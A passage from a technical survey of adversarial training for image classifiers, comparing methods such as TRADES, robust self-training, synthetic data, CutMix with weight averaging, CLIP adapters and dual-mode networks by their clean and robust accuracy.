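Only ARAT and RAAT improve both clean and robust accuracy. RAAT's advantage is small but better supported, since the same group trained it and its baseline with identical settings. When Wang and colleagues added RAAT to the code for ReBAT, a stronger baseline, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. ARAT's advantage is much larger, but its figures come from a different laboratory and training schedule than the baseline in the table, which may explain some of the difference.

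TRADES, RPAT, and friendly and helper-based training each improve either clean accuracy or robustness and reduce the other. They can still be useful. A developer who wants more clean accuracy may welcome helper-based training's exchange of 2.63 points for 1.27, provided that a smaller perturbation budget or a lower β would not have given a better trade-off.

CA-AT and the dummy classes have a much worse tradeoff, losing about three points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained. The baseline in the CA-AT paper is weak, which suggests that the training recipe causes part of CA-AT's drop in robustness.

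Single-number scores do not resolve these cases. Waseda and colleagues add clean and robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues average them, which ranks methods in the same order. Both scores give the two accuracies equal weight, but clean accuracy matters much more than robust accuracy in an application that is rarely attacked.

### Sweeping β to see the difference

It is fairer to compare a new method with TRADES across a range of β values than at a single value. Each β gives one point on a graph of clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and varying β traces a curve. The new method is an improvement if its point lies beyond this curve, with higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. If its point lies on the curve, TRADES could match it with a different β.

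1. Fix everything that β does not control: the network, data, number of passes, perturbation budget, weight averaging and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Use the same settings for TRADES and the new method.
2. Train TRADES at several values of β, such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
3. Train the new method at several settings of its own main control, since it has a curve too.
4. Measure clean and robust accuracy for every network, with an adaptive attack if the new method changes how the network produces its answer.
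5. Compare the curves at equal robust accuracy, interpolating between neighbouring points, and repeat the closest comparisons with other seeds.

The useful range of β depends on the penalty. When Wang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10, TRADES and MART were most robust at values of about 6 to 8, while RAAT and the method by Tack and colleagues were most robust between 1 and 3. Using TRADES's value of 6 with another penalty could therefore make that penalty look worse than it is. Values above the peak are a poor choice for any user because they don't improve robustness further.

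Varying the training budget can also trace a curve of clean against robust accuracy, and the four TRADES-AWP networks in the earlier table form one such curve. On the same architecture, Waseda and colleagues report 90.81% clean and 51.19% robust accuracy for one ARAT network. Compared with TRADES-AWP at its default budget of 8/255, ARAT gains 5.93 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.16 points of robustness, which looks like another trade of robustness for clean accuracy.

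The curve separates the effect of a smaller training budget from ARAT's own contribution. At a budget between 4/255 and 5/255, TRADES-AWP would reach 51.19% robust accuracy with about 88.9% clean accuracy. Lowering the budget therefore accounts for roughly 4.1 of the 5.93 points gained in clean accuracy, and ARAT adds the remaining 1.9. A second ARAT network, trained at 9/255, supports this estimate. It has 89.83% clean and 52.60% robust accuracy, while TRADES-AWP at 5/255 has almost the same robust accuracy (52.63%) but 2.07 points less clean accuracy.

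With weight averaging, ARAT moves further from the curve, reaching 90.06% clean accuracy and 54.03% robust accuracy. At that level of robustness, TRADES-AWP would have a clean accuracy of about 86.6%, so the gap widens to 3.4 points. Some of that gap comes from the averaging, which Waseda and colleagues did not apply to TRADES-AWP.

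## Adding data, model capacity and pretrained weights

A team can also keep the same loss and train on more images, use a larger network, or start from better pretrained weights. Training on more images has raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points without lowering robustness, a larger gain than any change to the loss has produced. These approaches require more computation, a source of suitable images, or both.

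### Robust self-training

If a shortage of images causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue, more images should reduce it. Labels are often the expensive part, and robust self-training needs few of them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, describe three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images, without perturbations.
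2. Run it on the unlabelled images and keep its answers as labels, known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss such as TRADES. A weight w sets how much the pseudo-labelled images count.

The first network isn't robust, but it doesn't need to be, because it only labels unperturbed images, which it does with about 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second network learns to keep its prediction stable under small changes to each image, which doesn't require the true label. In a regression example, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training lowers both clean and robust error compared with robust training on the labelled data alone.

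Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. To select them, they trained a classifier to recognize the ten classes plus "none of these", kept the 50,000 best matches for each class, and removed images close to the test set. Robust accuracy in the table is the lowest accuracy under several PGD attacks and one other attack, at ε = 8/255.

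| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 more images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, same images | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The gain holds up under AutoAttack, where RobustBench lists the self-trained network at 59.53% and TRADES at 53.08%.

The robust network's clean accuracy is 6.7 points lower than that of the vanilla baseline in the last row, which used the same extra images. Without the extra images, the gap is about 11.1 points, so adding them reduces it by roughly 40%.

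Pseudo-labels do almost as well as real ones. On SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1% and robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. With the true labels, the figures were 97.5% and 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labelled images combined with the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than all 50,000 labelled images alone.

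The first 100,000 extra images produced about half the gain of all 500,000, so returns diminish. The extra images must also resemble the task's images, although Carmon and colleagues still saw robustness improve when half of them were irrelevant. CIFAR-10 is a favorable case because it was drawn from a collection of 80 million images, and few datasets have a source that large.

### Generated images

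A diffusion model can supply the missing images. It learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, and once trained it can generate any number of new pictures. The WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench that was trained with 20 million such images has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports 84.32% and 54.44% for the same architecture trained with TRADES on the original 50,000 images. The first network also trained for longer, so the generated images alone don't explain the differences of 8.12 and 12.87 points.

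The quality of the images matters as well as their number. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. One generator's FID fell from 35.54 with five steps per image to 1.82 with twenty. Networks trained with the worse images overfitted sooner and gained less from additional images.

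Real images are not essential if the synthetic ones are good. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on synthetic images, and it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their other record attempts used one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

Results on CIFAR-10 may overstate the benefits of this approach too. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, point out that training the generator also takes computation, and that its images lack variety when the original dataset is small or high-resolution. The teams that most need more data, such as one with 2,000 medical scans, are therefore the least likely to get a good generator.

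### Augmentation with weight averaging

Augmentation makes new training images by altering the ones already in hand. For years it seemed useless in adversarial training beyond flips and small crops. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it works when combined with weight averaging. Their preferred augmentation, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly after every update:

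θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ denotes the current weights and θ′ the averaged copy. With τ set to 0.999, the copy mostly reflects the last few thousand updates. The team deploys the averaged copy.

Neither CutMix nor averaging improves robust accuracy much by itself, but combining them does. On a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was 53.66% with simple cropping, 54.44% with cropping and averaging, about 52.5% with CutMix, and 57.50% with CutMix and averaging.

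Robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training, explains this. With simple cropping, the average includes weights that are getting worse. CutMix prevents the decline, so recent versions of the network perform about equally well, though they still make different mistakes. In one run, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions and found that each made about 888 errors on 10,000 test images that the other two did not. Averaging the versions' weights has much the same effect as combining their predictions by vote.

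Clean accuracy improves only if the network is large enough:

| Network, with weight averaging | Cropping, clean / robust | CutMix, clean / robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 / 50.52 | 80.57 / 52.28 | −2.55 / +1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 / 52.52 | 83.35 / 54.80 | −1.33 / +2.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32 / 54.44 | 86.09 / 57.50 | +1.77 / +3.06 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 85.80 / 55.69 | 87.80 / 59.25 | +2.00 / +3.56 |
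| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02 / 57.17 | 87.25 / 60.07 | +1.23 / +2.90 |

The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks plus a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn. They may be slightly too high, because this combination gave 30.50% for one CIFAR-100 network, while the full AutoAttack gave 29.80%.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on small networks to a lack of capacity. Strong augmentation makes the training images less like the test images, and a small network that must also resist attacks cannot fit both kinds well. Their method, DAJAT, trains on cropped and strongly augmented images together, with separate batch normalization layers for each kind, and uses the layers for cropped images at test time.

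### Adversarial examples as extra data

When data are scarce, adversarial examples can themselves act as augmentation and raise clean performance. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, tested this on simulated particle collisions, where a small network separates events that contain a Higgs boson from background events. They cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, so that the network was clearly short of data, and then proceeded as follows:

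1. Train a network on the 5,000 events.
2. Attack those events, with an attack that keeps the distribution of each measurement and the correlations between measurements almost unchanged.
3. Add the altered events to the training set, which at most doubles it.
4. Reset the weights and train again from scratch.

Clean AUROC rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random Higgs event a higher score than a random background event.

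The baseline network was trained without augmentation, so random changes of the same size might have helped too. The procedure also differs from standard adversarial training because it computes the altered events once and never updates them.

Bechtle and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce clean performance instead of improving it once a network has enough data, but they did not measure clean performance as the training set grew. Kurakin's ImageNet results are consistent with this warning, since adversarial training slightly lowered clean accuracy there. A one-point gain with 5,000 events therefore does not justify expecting a gain with 150,000.

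### Larger networks

Larger networks are usually more robust and more accurate, but they need more images to justify their size. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out the balance in 2024 by training WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the test loss, which mixes clean and adversarial performance, to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

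N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Poor images raise both B and E.

Ten-step adversarial training took about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the size of the dataset. Under the fit, N and D should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large.

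Earlier teams had made their networks too large for the computation they spent on training. The previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, had 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights on more images and reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. The smaller network needs less than a third of the computation to run. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

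The formula also predicted a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, however much computation a team uses. Getting close to it would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members try to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, the three would average 90.46% accuracy on the attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class, and some clearly showed a different one.

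Perturbations of 8/255 can change what a person sees, at least when the attacker targets a very robust network. Preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training create such images too. If they do, the network is learning some wrong labels. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because there were only three judges, all from the research team.

Later results have passed the 2024 record but remain far below the ceiling. Wu and colleagues' 2025 vision transformer beats the record by 2.08 points of clean accuracy and 1.26 points of robust accuracy. The ceiling was estimated by fitting a curve to WideResNets only, and transformers may follow a different curve.

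### Guidance from a clean model

A network trained only on clean images has higher clean accuracy than a robust one, so it can serve as a teacher. Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT), a 2020 method by Cui and colleagues, trains both networks at the same time. The clean network trains normally, while the robust network receives perturbed images and learns to match the clean network's scores on the unperturbed versions. If the clean network scores three classes 4, 1 and 0, and the robust network scores them 2, 1.5 and 0.5 on the perturbed image, the mean squared difference is (4 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 1.5, and training reduces it. The scores carry more information than the label because they also show which wrong classes the image resembles. LBGAT discards the clean network after training.

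LBGAT adds little computation, because its clean network is trained without adversarial examples. But its advantage is modest by later standards. Rebuffi and colleagues list it at 60.64% clean and 29.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10. Their own smaller WideResNet-28-10, trained with CutMix and weight averaging, reached 62.97% and 29.80%.

ARREST, which Suzuki and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the clean network both as a teacher and as a starting point:

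1. Train a vanilla network and keep a frozen copy.
2. Continue training the original on adversarial examples.
3. Penalize the distance between its internal representations and those of the frozen copy, so that clean images keep their old representations.
4. When an image's representation has drifted too far, train on a non-adversarial version of that image instead.

The aim resembles that of ARAT, which also protects clean representations but takes its target from the network being trained. A frozen target cannot deteriorate, but it may depend on fragile features that a robust network cannot reproduce.

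### Adapting a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can damage a large pretrained model more than a small one, because the large model has more abilities to lose. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned from image-text pairs on the web and can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. FARE, a standard method, makes CLIP robust by fine-tuning all the weights of its image encoder on ImageNet. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy on 16 datasets from 69.8% to 56.2%.

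To locate the damage, Nie and colleagues replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with FARE's, one after another, starting at the input. On a set of object photographs, replacing only the first layer, which converts patches of the image into vectors, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers contributed little. On flower photographs, which differ from FARE's training data, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy, apparently because those layers had specialized in ImageNet.

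Their method, R-Adapt, therefore freezes all of CLIP's weights and makes two changes near the input. A filter blurs away the finest detail in the image, where much of an adversarial perturbation sits. Then a fixed set of numbers, the anchor, partly or wholly replaces the output of the first attention module:

new output = α × anchor + β × original output

The simplest anchor is CLIP's response to a plain white image and requires no training. The best version, R-Adapt+, starts from that response and adjusts only the anchor on 2,000 adversarial images, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Both changes apply to every image, unlike adapters that switch between a clean and a robust mode.

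| Model, average of 16 datasets | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | Auto-PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, white-image anchor | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

On average, R-Adapt+ loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy, while FARE loses 13.6. R-Adapt+ loses more than its average on food photographs, where accuracy falls from 90.8% to 81.5%, and on satellite images, where it falls from 54.8% to 45.6%.

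The robust accuracy figures are less reliable. Nie and colleagues present the Auto-PGD column as AutoAttack, but they ran AutoAttack's components separately, so no figure gives the share of images classified correctly under all of them. Auto-PGD should be at least as strong as plain PGD, yet the white-image version is 9.2 points more accurate under Auto-PGD than under PGD. Under a third attack, that version's accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 53.9% when the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. These results suggest that the attacks missed some adversarial examples. R-Adapt+ is no more accurate than FARE under PGD, and it might be less accurate under an adaptive attack.

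Freezing weights does not preserve clean accuracy automatically. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues froze over 96% of the weights of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Their method, SAFT, runs one pass of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then updates only those. They compared it with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

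| Method | Weights trained | Clean / robust | Peak memory | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.04 / 41.16 | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51 / 38.63 | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 hours |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55 / 41.61 | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 hours |

SAFT matches the robustness of full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy is 2.49 points lower. On a smaller transformer, its clean accuracy is 4.96 points lower. SAFT uses 15% less memory but saves almost no time, because it still computes every gradient before discarding most of them.

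The loss function made more difference. With TRADES, SAFT reached 87.00% clean and 41.04% robust accuracy, and full fine-tuning reached 86.24% and 41.38%. These clean accuracies are still more than nine points below the 96.26% that the same transformer reached without adversarial training.

### What a fixed compute budget buys

The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the compute each option needs on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, for 400 passes over 50,000 images. That is 20 million images, counting repeats, and about 5.6 × 10^18 operations. Training took 2.5 hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU machine-learning chips. The other times in the table assume the same time per operation. All five networks use weight averaging.

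| Network and data | Operations | Time on 32 cores | Clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, cropping | 5.6 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours | 84.32 / 54.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CutMix | 5.6 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours | 86.09 / 57.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16, cropping | 4.2 × 10^19 | 19 hours | 86.02 / 57.17 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CutMix | 4.2 × 10^19 | 19 hours | 87.25 / 60.07 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 500 million mostly synthetic images | over 10^21 | over 18 days | 93.68 / 73.71 |

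The smaller network trained with CutMix does slightly better than a network 7.4 times as large trained without it, and CutMix adds almost no compute. CutMix should therefore be tried first, except on a network as small as a ResNet-18, where averaging alone is safer for clean accuracy.

New images are the next thing to add. They need not lengthen training, because one pass over 20 million different images takes as much computation as 400 passes over 50,000. The extra work is in finding or generating them. Robust self-training also requires training one vanilla network, which takes about a tenth of the computation of training a robust one on the same number of images. A larger network is worth the extra computation only after new images have been added, and the dataset should grow with it.

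Pretrained weights suit a team with a single graphics card. Fully fine-tuning the vision transformer took under five hours on one consumer card and reached 85.04% clean accuracy, similar to the small WideResNet, but its robust accuracy was more than 13 points lower. SAFT makes sense only if memory is the limiting factor.

For a model like CLIP, R-Adapt+ needs by far the least compute of the options. It processes 2,000 images ten times, or 20,000 in all, whereas FARE processes about 2.6 million. A team that chooses it should use some of the compute this frees to run an adaptive attack with many restarts before relying on the robust accuracy.

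## Training one network with a clean mode and a robust mode

Most adversarially trained networks process every image in the same way, whether or not an attacker has altered it. An augmentation flag lets one network process clean and perturbed images differently. The flag is an extra input or a switch that indicates which kind of image the network is receiving. Setting it to "clean" or "perturbed" puts the network in clean mode or robust mode, respectively. A few mode-specific parameters change with the flag, and all the other weights stay the same.

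A mode flag could let one network achieve either high accuracy or high robustness on the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, where no single classifier can have both. The network could compute the strong feature and the average of the weak ones with shared weights, then multiply each by a mode-specific scale. Clean mode would scale the strong feature by 0 and the weak average by 1, giving over 99.99% clean accuracy, and robust mode would swap the scales, giving 95% robust accuracy.

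The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness remains within each mode. Clean mode would have almost no robustness, so having two modes helps only if the flag selects the right one, and an attacker may try to influence the person or system that sets it.

### Separate batch normalization

The idea came from a puzzling result in hybrid training. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet against a 30-step PGD attack that pushed each image, within a budget of 16/255, towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They tested the network with 2,000 steps of the same attack. Training on perturbed images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy. Adding the clean versions of the same images, with α = 0.5, cut this to 20.9%.

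Xie and Yuille suspected that batch normalization was at fault. Under their two-domain hypothesis, clean and perturbed images come from different domains, so the mean and standard deviation of a mixed batch suit neither kind. To test this, they gave the network one full set of batch normalization layers for clean images and another for perturbed images, and processed the two kinds in separate batches. Both kinds still shared the convolutional filters, which hold nearly all the weights.

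| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | – |
| Perturbed images only | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Hybrid, shared normalization | – | 20.9% |
| Hybrid, separate normalization, clean mode | 79.3% | – |
| Hybrid, separate normalization, robust mode | 64.4% | 38.3% |

In clean mode, the network slightly outperformed ordinary training, and in robust mode it came within a point of pure adversarial training. The robust accuracies look high for such a large attack budget because the attack succeeded only if the network predicted one particular class out of a thousand, which is easier to withstand than an attack that succeeds with any wrong class.

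Xie and Yuille also took the network trained on perturbed images and retrained only its normalization layers on clean ones, which raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73.0%. But a network trained only on clean images had 0% robust accuracy after they retrained just its normalization layers on perturbed images. Shared filters therefore need to learn from perturbed images to be useful in both modes.

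### AdvProp's gains by model size

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used separate normalization purely to raise clean accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial examples as extra training data and gives them their own normalization layers. These layers add about 0.5% to the parameters of their largest standard network and are discarded after training, leaving only the clean mode.

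"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" tested AdvProp on ImageNet with EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. The perturbation budgets used in training ranged from 1/255 to 4/255.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp at 4/255 | AdvProp at its best budget | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.6% | +0.3 |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.6% | +0.4 |
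| B2 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | +0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | +0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | +0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | +0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% | +0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% | +0.7 |

The gain grows with network size. It is less certain for small networks because Xie and colleagues chose the best of four budgets on the same images they used to report accuracy. At a fixed budget of 4/255, none of the three smallest networks gained accuracy, and B0 lost 0.2 points. The three smallest did best at 1/255, and the two largest at 4/255. The accuracy of an even larger network, B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%.

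The benefit was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. AdvProp raised B7's accuracy there from 37.7% to 44.7%.

Separate normalization explains only part of these gains. Hybrid training with shared normalization gave B7, a very large EfficientNet, a clean accuracy of 85.1%, so 0.6 points of its 0.7-point gain came from the adversarial examples alone. Separate layers added 0.9 points on B0 and even more on ResNets, where hybrid training with shared layers lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

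### Building the network

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) generalized the design so that the mode-specific parameters can be any small part of the network, not just normalization layers. The developer duplicates this part so that each mode has its own copy. Such parts are called adapters, a term from earlier work on networks that share most of their weights across several tasks.

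Write ψ for the shared weights, φ_clean for the parameters used only in clean mode, and φ_adv for those used only in robust mode. The hybrid loss then becomes:

loss = α × L(f(x; ψ, φ_clean), y) + (1 − α) × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv), y)

Here f(x; ψ, φ) is the network's output for image x with those parameters. The only change from ordinary hybrid training is that each term has its own φ. In pseudocode, the training loop is:

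```
choose a small part of the network
make two copies of it: φ_clean and φ_adv
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ          = PGD attack on (x, y), run through ψ and φ_adv
    loss_clean = L(f(x;     ψ, φ_clean), y)
    loss_adv   = L(f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv),   y)
    loss       = α * loss_clean + (1 − α) * loss_adv
    update ψ, φ_clean and φ_adv to lower the loss
```

The clean loss changes ψ and φ_clean, the adversarial loss changes ψ and φ_adv, and neither touches the other mode's parameters.

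The attack must run in robust mode, because the inner maximum is the loss under the perturbation that is worst for the network with φ_adv. An attack run in clean mode would target clean mode's weaknesses, so robust mode would train on perturbations that may have little effect on it. Likewise, in testing, robust mode's robust accuracy is meaningful only if the attacker computed gradients through φ_adv.

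With a two-step attack, each update takes about four gradient calculations, one more than pure adversarial training, because of the added clean loss.

Rebuffi and colleagues reduced the mode-specific part to a single vector. Their main network, ViT-B16, is a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It then adds a classification token, which is learned in training and is the same for every image. The patch tokens can draw information from this token through attention at every layer.

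In many transformers, the final classifier takes the classification token as its input. Rebuffi and colleagues used a version whose classifier takes the average of the patch tokens instead. The classification token can therefore affect the output only by changing how the network processes the patches, as a mode flag should. The researchers trained two classification tokens, one for each mode, and swapping them switches the network between modes.

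### Results with 768 extra parameters

Rebuffi and colleagues trained the network from scratch on ImageNet for 300 passes, with α = 0.5, a budget of 4/255 and a two-step PGD attack. They measured robust accuracy with forty-step PGD at the same budget. For comparison, they tried three larger mode-specific parts: the layer that turns patches into tokens, the position codes that record where each patch lies, and the scales and offsets of the normalization layers.

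| Training | Extra parameters | Clean mode: clean accuracy | Robust mode: clean accuracy | Robust mode: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patch-embedding layers | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |
| Two sets of position codes | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| Two sets of scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Two classification tokens | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

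The baselines have only one mode:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Perturbed images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Hybrid, no flag | 82.37% | 0% |

Without a flag, hybrid training produced a network with no robustness and slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. Adding the flag's 768 parameters, about 0.0009% of the total, gave 49.87% robust accuracy in robust mode and raised clean accuracy in clean mode to 83.56%. The extra computation cannot explain clean mode's gain of 0.92 points over ordinary training, because the network without a flag used the same amount and did worse than ordinary training.

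Which part of the network Rebuffi and colleagues duplicated made almost no difference. Duplicating the patch-embedding layer instead of the classification token added 770 times as many parameters, but it raised robust accuracy by only 0.82 points and did not improve clean accuracy. Apparently the mode-specific part only has to provide a small signal that indicates the task to the shared layers.

In robust mode, however, the network's robust accuracy is 6.32 points below that of pure adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is only 0.81 points higher. A system that always ran in robust mode would do better with an ordinary adversarially trained network. The two-mode network is better when many inputs can safely go through clean mode, whose clean accuracy is 6.68 points above that of the pure adversarially trained network. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that blending the two tokens gives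 intermediate behaviour.

### The weight of the clean loss

In a network without a flag, raising α, the weight on the clean loss, normally increases clean accuracy and reduces robustness. With two classification tokens, Rebuffi and colleagues found that lowering α from 1 to 0.4 improved both clean mode's clean accuracy and robust mode's robust accuracy. Below 0.4, the usual trade-off returned, with robustness rising and clean accuracy falling.

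The customary α = 0.5 was therefore a worse choice here than 0.4, which raised clean accuracy in clean mode from 83.56% to 83.76% and robust accuracy in robust mode from 49.87% to 52.19%. The first-layer filters also changed with α. They resembled those of an adversarially trained network at 0.2 and those of a normally trained network at 0.8. At 0.4 and 0.6 they showed circular and star-shaped patterns that neither kind of training produces by itself, so the shared layers had learned something other than an average of the two.

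Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the robustness test at α = 0.4 with AutoAttack and a further attack that targets particular wrong classes. Accuracy fell to 49.55% in robust mode and to 54.15% with pure adversarial training. The gap widened from 4.00 to 4.60 points, so the weaker test had only slightly overstated the flagged network's robustness relative to pure adversarial training. The flagged network is robust, but its accuracy under attack is more than four points below what the same transformer reaches with pure adversarial training.

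### Why one-step attacks fail

This budget requires at least two attack steps. Rebuffi and colleagues tried the one-step methods Fast-AT and N-FGSM, which add random noise before the step to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

| Training attack | Robust mode: robust accuracy | Clean mode: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step N-FGSM | 0% | 81.00% |
| One-step Fast-AT | 0% | 81.31% |
| Two-step PGD | 49.87% | 83.56% |
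| Five-step PGD | 50.27% | 83.60% |

When training uses one-step perturbations, robust mode has no robustness, and clean mode is more than a point less accurate than a network trained the ordinary way. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect catastrophic overfitting. Once the perturbations no longer caused errors in robust mode, the shared layers would stop learning anything useful from them, and clean mode would stop benefiting too.

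AdvProp's smallest networks did best with a one-step attack at a budget of 1/255. The attack may have stayed useful because a single gradient describes the loss well over such a short distance. At 4/255, a developer should use at least two steps and check robust mode with a multi-step attack during training. A collapse in robust accuracy under that attack is also an early sign that clean accuracy will fall.

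The number of attack steps in training matters more when clean and adversarial images share normalization. When Xie and Yuille cut the steps from 30 to 5, robust accuracy fell from 20.9% to almost zero with shared normalization, compared with a drop of 7.1 points with separate normalization.

### Results on other datasets

Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer from scratch, again with two classification tokens, on seven other datasets, including SUN-397 (photographs of scenes), RESISC-45 (aerial and satellite images) and DMLab (views from a simulated 3D environment). All the figures are clean accuracies in clean mode.

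| Dataset | Ordinary training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48% | 99.56% | 99.67% | 99.68% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.63% | 96.68% | 97.07% | 97.00% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21% | 80.88% | 81.02% | 80.97% | 81.27% |
| SVHN | 97.88% | 98.38% | 98.14% | 97.83% | 96.18% |
| SUN-397 | 65.24% | 67.08% | 67.27% | 67.32% | 65.97% |
| RESISC-45 | 94.03% | 95.09% | 95.20% | 94.86% | 94.12% |
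| DMLab | 55.66% | 58.94% | 57.99% | 57.81% | 53.64% |

At perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 2/255, clean mode was more accurate than ordinary training on every dataset, by as much as 3.28 points. At 8/255, it was less accurate than ordinary training by 1.70 points on SVHN and 2.02 on DMLab. A developer who wants only clean accuracy could therefore start at 2/255, and one who needs robustness at 8/255 should check that clean mode is still at least as accurate as ordinary training.

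These gains may be larger than most developers would see. Transformers trained from scratch on small datasets do poorly, so they have much to gain from any regularizer. Rebuffi and colleagues report only clean accuracy for these datasets, so the results don't show how well robust mode performed.

Hybrid training on ImageNet also gave a better starting point for other tasks. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the flagged ImageNet network, without perturbations, on five of these datasets. Starting from the robust token, accuracy averaged 88.40%, compared with 87.35% for a vanilla ImageNet network and 87.29% for an adversarially trained one. Starting from the clean token instead made little difference, with an average of 88.28%.

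### Two domains or two tasks?

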